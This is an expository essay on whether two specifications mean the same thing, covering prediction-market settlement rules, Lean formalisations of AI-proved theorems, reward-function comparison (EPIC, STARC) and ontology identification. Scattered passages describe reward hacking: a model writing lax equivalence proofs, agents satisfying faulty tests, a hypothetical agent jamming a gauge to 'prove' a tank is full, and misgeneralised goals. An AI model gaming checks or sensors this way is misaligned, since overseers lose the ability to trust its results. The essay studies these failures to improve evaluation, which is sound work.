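The CFTC has asked about settlement terms but does not appear to have standardised them. After the Cardi B dispute, it distanced itself, saying that platforms follow their own rulebooks, which the agency doesn't write. In March 2026 it asked the public what it should consider about exchanges' rules on "resolution criteria", including disputes over how a contract settles, according to *2026 Membership Book*.

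Its staff have also criticised some exchanges for filing one broad template to cover many possible new contracts. Markets Media reported that this made it hard for staff to tell whether an exchange had properly evaluated each contract's settlement method and data sources.

The CFTC's formal rules deal with other matters. The agency approved one on 23 November about the trading data that platforms must report, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). On 4 December it approved another, on contracts that involve specified activities, as Newsroom America reported in *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The June proposal for that rule concerned the types of contract that exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues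 Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The proposal covered only one of the subjects the CFTC had raised in March, and the agency said that more rules might follow.

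## Can a proof checker confirm that a formal statement says what was meant?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement says what its author meant. People can misjudge this even in mathematics, which should be the easiest case because its formal statements are built entirely from exact definitions, whereas prediction market rules are in English. AI systems have produced valid proofs of statements that were easier than people expected, and experts spent part of autumn 2026 working out what some new proofs had proved.

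Most of these proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks every step. If it accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, unless the kernel itself has a bug. (It has had at least one, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.)

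The post gives the example of misstating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that this holds for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had excluded 0 but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, even though it would cover only a case that Fermat himself could prove in the seventeenth century.

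### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean within hours.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. List the powers of each base. Can you make every sufficiently large whole number by adding up different entries from these lists? The bases d₁, …, dᵣ must satisfy

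1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1. Erdős asked two versions of the question.

| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest power allowed | d⁰, which is 1 | dᵏ, for any chosen k of at least 1 |
| Common factors | No restriction | The bases must have no factor common to all of them |
| Lists for 3, 4 and 7 | 1, 3, 9, …; 1, 4, 16, …; 1, 7, 49, … | With k = 1: 3, 9, …; 4, 16, …; 7, 49, … |
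| Can you make 15? | Yes, 7 + 4 + 3 + 1 | No |

The decisive difference is whether the lists include the number 1. The condition on common factors matters only if they don't. For example, if every base is even, then without 1 every sum is even.

With 1 available, the proof is short. Sort all the powers by size and use them one at a time. Suppose the next one is x. For each base d, the smallest power not yet used is some dᵉ that is at least x, so the powers of d already used add up to

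1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on them. Each new power x is therefore at most one more than the total T of the powers before it. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if sums of the earlier powers give every number up to T, then adding x extends the range to T + x without a gap.

Without 1, each base contributes 1 less to the total. For 3, 4 and 7, the argument then shows only that each new power exceeds the earlier total by at most 4, which allows gaps like the one at 15. The harder problem is whether such gaps eventually stop.

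In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom later did so. He wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two 1997 problem collections, but that it did not appear to address the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

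Neither Lean nor the translation into Lean was at fault. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who ran Aristotle on the problem, called his statement "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao says that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. If so, what Erdős wrote differed from what he meant, and comparing the Lean code with the website could not have revealed the difference.

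An author's intention can be as hard to recover for a theorem as it was for Aon's hedge. It isn't certain that Erdős meant the harder version in 1997. Bloom suggests that Erdős may have misstated the problem, but notes that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either, weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

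### Why any two theorems imply each other

AI systems now translate mathematics into Lean faster than people can read the results, so researchers want an automatic test that compares a new formal statement, the candidate, with a reference that people have already checked. The obvious test is to prove each statement from the other.

That test accepts many pairs of statements that mean different things. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains proofs of both, so a program can show that the first implies the second by copying the library's proof of the second, without using the first. It can prove the other direction the same way. The two statements are therefore logically equivalent, although neither is a translation of the other.

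Defining equivalence by YES-regions works for events, which may or may not happen, but it has the same weakness when applied to mathematical truths. A theorem holds in every possible state of the world, so its YES-region is the whole set of outcomes, and any two theorems have the same one. Carnap's test cannot distinguish them either. If somebody proves the harder version of problem 124, Lean will accept a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

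Stronger AI makes this worse, because a system that can prove more statements outright can "derive" more of them from each other.

### Restricting the steps

Qi Liu and colleagues presented a restricted test called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) at a conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Assume the reference without proof.
2. Try to prove the candidate from it, using only a limited set of proof commands. Lean first searches its library for a fact that finishes the proof. If that fails, a language model tries, using only eleven commands.
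3. Swap the two statements and repeat. Accept the pair if both directions succeed.

Suppose the reference is "if n² is even, then n is even". One candidate is "if m² is divisible by 2, then m is divisible by 2". The two differ only in the variable name and the use of "divisible by 2" for "even", so BEq should accept the pair. Another candidate, "if n is even, then n² is even", is also true, but it is the converse of the reference, and no renaming or rewording turns one into the other.

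BEq can still give a wrong result, because the library search in step 2 may find a proof of the converse that never uses the reference. Li and colleagues found that BEq and its successor, BEq+, check whether the name of the assumed statement appears in the text of the proof, but the name can appear in a proof that doesn't need the statement.

BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so it gives the same answer every time. It comes from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), which also introduced ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 pairs of statements. People labelled each pair by whether the candidate was faithful to the original mathematics. *Precision* is the share of accepted pairs that people judged correct, and *recall* is the share of correct pairs that the test accepts.

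| Test | Pairs and labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library search only | All of ProofNetVerif | 100% | 30.9% |
| BEq+ | All of ProofNetVerif | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| BEq+ | 1,303 test pairs, original labels | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| SemantEq-Eval | 1,303 test pairs, original labels | 100% | 51.4% |
| BEq+ | 1,303 test pairs, revised labels | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq-Eval | 1,303 test pairs, revised labels | 100% | 65.6% |
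| SemantEq-ProofAudit with GPT-5.6 Sol | 511 selected pairs, revised labels | 100% | 81.1% |

The first row is the simplest form of BEq, without the language model. It accepted only pairs that people considered correct, but it missed more than two thirds of such pairs.

SemantEq, from October 2026, permits four kinds of step, defined before any search begins: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, changing variables, and weakening the statement (for example, by dropping one of two claims joined by "and"). Two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. If a chain in one direction loses information, there is usually no chain back. SemantEq-Eval searches for these chains without a language model.

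SemantEq-ProofAudit instead lets a language model write the proofs and then inspects what each step does. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for any proof of equivalence that Lean would accept, it produced one for 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent. The audit rejected all 45. Rejecting such proofs matters if developers use the test as a training reward, because a model rewarded for passing a lax test learns to write unfaithful statements, much as coding agents learn to satisfy faulty tests.

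The audit's perfect precision is partly a result of how Li and colleagues chose the 104 pairs, nearly all of which come from their review of the labels. They changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of these pairs because their own programs had failed to accept them. A pair that the programs wrongly accepted would not have been selected this way. Still, people made every final decision, and SemantEq-Eval also beat BEq+ under the original labels, so the ranking probably holds.

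The test in *AIProver* (2026) rejects a match if either statement is provable on its own. This prevents two unrelated theorems from being accepted as a match, but it can also reject a perfect translation of an easy theorem. ShadowBench, another 2026 test that Li and colleagues describe, uses several consequences that a correct statement should have instead of a single reference. A language model drafts these consequences, and experts review them. The candidate must imply each consequence, and all of them together must imply the candidate.

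All of these tests depend on something people have already checked. Li and colleagues point out that a candidate that copies a mistake in its reference will pass SemantEq. If the reference for problem 124 had been the easier version, a faithful copy would have scored perfectly.

### What people still had to check in autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena looked at 290 theorems with such code and reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the file covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

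Even finding out what a formal statement means can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all 5,600 carefully.

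Xena treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That argument is reasonable for some mistakes. If the code defined one of the groups on the list incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. The argument doesn't work for a definition that makes the list too broad, because that makes the theorem easier to prove.

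The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raised an issue closer to the one with Erdős 124. In September OpenAI proved that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the Millennium Prize problem allows a counterexample to include a force. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that the version without a force is the one that matters, and that experts expect the forced version to be much easier. It adds that people also disputed whether the Lean statement captured the informal one. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

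The most thorough public check concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's AI had produced a Lean proof that a mathematically well-defined version of the theory exists in four dimensions, and five experts formed a committee to examine it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version matched the informal one.

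In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee drew up stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

A theorem that a theory satisfying certain conditions exists can be too weak, because it is only as specific as those conditions. For instance, a theory in which particles never interact can satisfy physicists' general axioms for quantum field theories, so a proof that some theory satisfies them would establish nothing about the strong force. In the Yang–Mills case, the intended theory satisfied the formal conditions, but other theories could have satisfied them too. Lean could not detect this because a weak theorem can still have a valid proof. It had to be noticed by people who knew what Yang–Mills theory should look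 like.

Anthropic and OpenAI released two other Lean proofs within four hours of each other on 23–24 November. Both prove VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean code runs to about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's to about 440,000. It warns that a person still has to check whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the paper, without missing premises or altered definitions.

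What a formal statement means can also depend on the number system it uses. The best-known consequence of VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two polynomials that differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, and the new result implies that the permanent is hard to compute over ordinary numbers. But in some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. "The permanent is hard to compute" is false there, and a proof of VP ≠ VNP has to use another polynomial. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper covers "every field", so its Lean statement must cover these systems too. A statement about the permanent over ordinary numbers would be narrower, even if it had the same title.

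To determine whether the two companies proved the same statement, a person, or a restricted test such as SemantEq, has to compare the definitions. A proof that each theorem implies the other would not settle the question. Each company's file already contains a proof of its own theorem, so anyone who got both files to run in a single Lean project could combine them into a valid proof that the theorems are equivalent, regardless of what the theorems mean.

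### From theorems to events

Some of this gets easier when a specification concerns a physical event. In the opening example's two definitions of default, let M be a missed payment, K a bankruptcy and X a debt exchange. Then A is "M or K", and B is "M or K or X". Neither is a theorem, because a company might pay all its debts on time, so a prover can't prove either one without assuming the other. It can derive B from A but not A from B. When the second derivation fails, a standard solver will return the disagreement region, which is the case where X is true and M and K are false.

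However, the result depends on the background assumptions. Suppose someone adds the axiom that every debt exchange goes through bankruptcy court, so that X implies K. A and B are then provably equivalent, and Lean will accept the proof. But if a company agrees an exchange privately with its lenders, the axiom is false and the two definitions give different results, even though the proof is valid.

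A proof checker also can't confirm what M, K and X stand for. In mathematics, a reader can trace a word like "prime" back through its definitions, but nothing in the logic connects M to a particular company's bank account. Both of Aon's swaps listed a "failure to pay", but by different borrowers. If a careless translator had used M for both, a proof checker would have confirmed that M is equivalent to M, even though the two failures were different events.

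More axioms would not entirely solve this problem. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that any set of sentences that is true under one interpretation is also true under others that attach the words to different things. Suppose an east tank holds water, a west tank holds acid, and "the supply tank" means the east one. The sentence "the supply tank holds water" is still true if "the supply tank" instead means the west tank and "holds water" applies to whichever tank holds acid. Every other true sentence also stays true if the rest of the words are reinterpreted to match, including any axiom added to rule out the swap.

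This is usually not a problem for mathematicians, because a relabelled copy of the whole numbers has all the same theorems. But someone who wants a drink needs actual water, not just something with the same formal structure. Many philosophers reply that causal contact with the world fixes what words refer to, as when Putnam's speaker points at a glass of water. They may well be right, but a proof checker can't examine the pointing, because it happens outside the formal system.

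An AI system often relies on a sensor to connect a formal term to the thing it refers to. An engineer might write the axiom "if the gauge reads full, the tank holds water". An agent that jams the gauge at full can then give a valid proof that the tank holds water, even if it is empty. Lean can list every axiom the proof relies on, including the one about the gauge, but someone still has to inspect the tank to find out whether that axiom holds.

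## When do two reward functions ask an agent for the same behaviour?

Two reward functions specify the same behaviour if they rank all the agent's possible ways of acting in the same order, even if their numbers differ. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step an agent takes, rather than the yes or no of a contract or theorem, and training or planning searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Researchers know exactly which changes to the numbers preserve the ranking, and they can measure how far apart two reward functions are. These methods work only if both functions describe the world with the same set of states.

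The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions
- the probability of each starting state
- the probability of moving to each state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such move
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the average total reward an agent gets by following it, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. An *optimal policy* has the highest value.

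Two reward functions can share their optimal policies without ranking the other policies in the same order. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, because training doesn't always find an optimal policy. When it doesn't, two functions with the same optimal policies may still disagree about which suboptimal policy is better.

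### Changes that make no difference

Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Any other positive multiple works too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a less obvious change called *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

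Ignoring the discount, the agent gains a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the bonus when it moves back. If it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting shrinks whatever is left at the end to nothing. Only the starting state matters, and the agent doesn't choose that. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking doesn't change. (If the task can end, the final states must have a potential of 0.)

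Other bonuses can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip forever by going forward and back. Potential shaping would also subtract 3 points for the move back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle with this kind of faulty bonus drove in circles 20–50 metres in radius.

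Any added bonus that isn't potential shaping changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of reward function and transition probabilities. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions.

If the transition probabilities are fixed and known, reward can also be redistributed among the possible next states without changing any policy's value. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 4 points in both cases. Changing the rewards to 0 in one state and 8 in the other keeps the average at 4. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution in *STARC*. They state that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one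 into the other.

### A robot with three places to wait

Suppose a hospital robot waits in one of three places between jobs, and chooses again every minute. The nurses want it at its charging dock. They don't mind the storeroom, but in the corridor it blocks the beds. The programmer gave the corridor a higher reward than the storeroom because it is nearer the dock. (The numbers are invented.)

| Where the robot ends up | Intended reward | Coded reward |
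|---|---|---|
| Dock | 10 | 10 |
| Storeroom | 5 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 5 |

If the robot always reaches the place it tries to move to, the optimal policy under both functions is to go to the dock and stay there, so someone watching the robot would see nothing wrong. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a discounted return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

Now suppose that the hospital buys more robots, and the dock is free only with probability *p*. A robot that heads for the dock and finds it taken has to wait in the corridor. Heading for the dock then earns, on average,

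- 10*p* per minute under the intended reward
- 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p* per minute under the coded reward.

The storeroom earns 5 under the intended reward, so the robot should head for the dock only if *p* is above 0.5. Under the coded reward, heading for the dock is best whenever *p* is above 0. At *p* = 0.4, a robot that follows the coded reward keeps trying the dock and is worth 40 to the nurses, compared with 50 if it went to the storeroom. At *p* = 0, it spends all its time in the corridor and is worth nothing.

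The two functions disagreed about the storeroom and the corridor from the start, so comparing their full rankings would have revealed the problem. But even identical rankings don't guarantee agreement after the transition probabilities change. The action that leads to two states with equal probability pays 4 in each. Redistribution could change those rewards to −96 and 104, which still average 4. If the probabilities then shift to 90% and 10%, the original reward still averages 4, but the redistributed one averages −76. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, when rewards can vary with the state the agent lands in, redistribution can produce any average for every action whose transition probabilities change. A reward function learned only from behaviour in one environment may therefore be worthless in another.

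### EPIC: removing the shaping before comparing

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares reward functions directly. The more obvious way to check a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and see what the agent does, but this is slow and would have missed the robot's problem while the dock was free. The paper's measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has three steps.

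1. Choose probability distributions over states, actions and transitions, such as uniform ones.
2. Convert each reward function R into a standard form C(R), where S, A and S′ are random draws and E is the average over them:
   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across the transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

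The standard form removes shaping because the extra terms cancel. Let *m* be the average potential. Shaping R by Φ adds the following to the four terms, in order:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²*m* − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γ*m*
- γ*m* − γ²*m*.

These add up to zero. The correlation in step 3 removes the effect of positive scaling, since multiplying a variable by a positive number doesn't change its correlations.

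The hospital robot's rewards depend only on where it ends up, so with uniform distributions the standard form is the reward minus its average of 5. For the dock, storeroom and corridor, the intended reward becomes 5, 0 and −5, and the coded reward becomes 5, −5 and 0. Their correlation is 25/50 = 0.5, so the EPIC distance is also 0.5. This distance is the same for every *p* because EPIC does not use the actual transition probabilities, which makes it useful as a warning when nobody knows where the agent will be deployed.

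Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from following the wrong function's optimal policy is at most

16*K*‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and *K* is larger when the distribution chosen in step 1 puts little weight on transitions that the optimal policies use. The bound goes to zero with the distance, but it can be very loose. For the robot with a free dock, *K* is 27, ‖R‖₂ is about 6.5 and the bound is nearly 14,000, although no policy can lose more than 100.

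The distance was more useful in their experiments. In a maze task, two learned reward functions with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced agents almost as good as one trained on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor agents. The pattern was the same in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

Two very different reward functions can still seem nearly identical if the transitions used to compare them miss the places where they differ. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When they took the transitions from an expert's runs, which never went near the spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. With a mixture of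 expert and random runs, it was 0.40. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Two definitions of default can similarly seem to agree if they are checked only against quiet years.

### STARC and worst-case regret

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take the transition probabilities into account. Skalse and colleagues first convert each reward function to a standard form that removes both shaping and redistribution. They then divide by its size to remove scaling, and measure the distance between the results. One such standard form is the average over next states S′ of

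R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V(s) is the value of starting in state s and following some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically. It also limits the *regret*, the amount an agent loses under R₁ by switching from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as high. Let *range* be the difference between the best and worst policies' values under R₁, and *d* the distance. For a given environment and version of STARC, there are positive constants *U* and *L* such that

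*L* × range × *d* ≤ worst-case regret ≤ *U* × range × *d*.

The upper bound guarantees a small loss when the distance is small. When the distance is large, the lower bound guarantees that an agent could switch to a policy that scores at least as well under R₂ and lose a lot under R₁. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Skalse and colleagues show that it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

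For the hospital robot, the standard form is each choice's average reward minus the average over all three choices. The table uses straight-line distance, so STARC distances range from 0 to 2.

| Chance that the dock is free | Best choice, intended reward | Best choice, coded reward | Share of range lost | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Dock | Dock | 0% | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 40% | Storeroom | Dock | 20% | 0.5 | 1.68 |
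| 0% | Storeroom | Corridor | 100% | 0.5 | 2.00 |

In the last row, the functions are exact opposites, since the robot can only end up in the storeroom or the corridor. In the first row, the distance is well above 0 even though the optimal policies match. A half-trained robot that moved from the storeroom to the corridor would improve under the coded reward and get worse under the intended one.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC, and 0.782 for DARD, a measure from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that also uses the transition probabilities. They calculated regret from optimal policies only, so this was a milder test than the worst case in the theorem.

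In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated by sampling, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance is 0. They estimated the distance between the function and its exact negative at 1.71, when the true distance is 2. The estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly, so the method could help someone choose between candidates, but it is a poor way to confirm that two functions are equivalent.

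### Missing data and missing rewards

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address practical obstacles to comparing reward functions. EPIC's averages include transitions that never happen. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested the effect by shaping a constant reward with random potentials, so EPIC's standard form should always have been about 0. With complete data it was, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the formula so that the shaping largely cancels within the transitions that the data contain. They object to STARC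 because calculating V can take about as much computation as the training run that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody may have written the intended reward down. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this situation. People compare pairs of recorded runs, and the coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces their preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

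(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the people and the function agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, and X₀ and Y₀ count pairs that only the function or only the people rated as tied. If they agree on 17 pairs out of 20 and disagree on three, the coefficient is 0.7. A score of 1 means complete agreement, but only on the runs that people saw. Recordings of the hospital robot at its dock could not distinguish the intended reward from the coded one.

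Other work examines how much of a reward function one needs to know. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) measures the distance between reward functions in a way that depends on their intended use. If they will only be used for planning under known transition probabilities, the distance between two functions with the same optimal policies can be 0, as it would be for the robot's two functions while the dock was free. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions about how people choose, observed behaviour is enough to compare the values of two policies without identifying the reward function. The comparison must use the same transition probabilities and discount factor throughout. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes results for finite sets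 of states about which rewards can be identified from behaviour, and extends them to much more general spaces.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward function. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When the coin was placed at random instead, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

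This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. EPIC and STARC could not have caught the problem by comparing the written reward with the intended one, because the two were identical and their distance was 0. The mismatch was between the written reward and the goal the agent had learned. In every training level, the agent would have received a reward for reaching the right-hand end at the same moment as the reward for the coin, so nothing in the training data favoured one goal over the other.

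In the original experiments, agents made the mistake less often as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with an agent called ACE, which trained on the original levels and then continued learning on the new ones without reward information. ACE still needed to see levels in which the coin and the end were in different places, so its success doesn't show that an agent could work out the right goal from the original levels alone.

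### The same states, correctly described

EPIC and STARC require both reward functions to use the same states, actions and discount factor. Neither checks whether the description of the states is adequate. Suppose the hospital's software records only whether the robot is at the dock, in the storeroom or in the corridor. The programmer corrects the coded reward to match the nurses' numbers, and every distance falls to 0. If a cleaner then unplugs the dock, the robot still earns the full 10 points a minute for sitting there with an empty battery.

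The nurses wanted a charged robot, but the list of states has no entry for a dock without power. Adding one would reveal the difference, but somebody would have to think of it. A faulty location sensor causes a similar problem, because a robot that is in the corridor but registers as docked gets 10 points under both functions. If the robot learns its own model of the hospital, and that model has no state for "dock", the two functions no longer have the same inputs, so the formulas for comparing them don't apply.

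## What does an objective refer to once the agent's picture of the world changes?

When an agent's picture of the world changes, its objective refers to nothing definite until someone supplies a rule for translating it into the new picture. Such a rule exists for very small models, but researchers have not agreed on one for the models that capable AI systems learn. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties its model uses to describe the world, such as the hospital robot's dock, storeroom and corridor. *Ontology identification* is the problem of ensuring that the agent's objective still refers to the same external facts when its ontology changes.

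*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers can define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, the definition no longer refers to anything in the model, and the agent can't use it to compare plans. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The Greek swaps had a similar problem when the old bonds ceased to exist, but ISDA could write a rule for future cases because it knew what sort of thing replaces a bond, while the designer of an AI may have no idea what will replace atoms.

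### An agent that makes diamonds

The best-known version of the problem comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make about as much diamond as physics allows. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, and a carbon atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend as diamond.

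Yudkowsky chose diamond because it can be defined far more exactly than happiness or justice. He also gave the agent as much computing power as it needs. If the problem is still unsolved under these assumptions, its difficulty cannot come only from vague human values or slow computers.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started, explains why the problem is still unsolved. It begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every program that could predict its sensor readings from its actions, gives more weight to those that predict well, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. To make AIXI produce diamonds instead of maximizing reward, a programmer would need a function that takes any of these programs and returns the number of diamonds in the world it describes.

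Nobody knows how to write that function. The program's output has a clear meaning because it predicts what the agent's webcam will show. But the calculations behind the output can take any form, so even if they include a perfect model of every atom, the programmer doesn't know how that model is encoded. More computing power would let the agent run more of these programs, but it wouldn't help anyone identify which parts of them represent diamonds.

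Suppose the programmer allows only hypotheses that are programs in a known format. In Arbital's example, the programmer knows the physics of about 1900, so every hypothesis is a simulation of indivisible atoms in which carbon has the label 6. The function can then easily measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to four other 6s. But the agent's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its hypotheses contain. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

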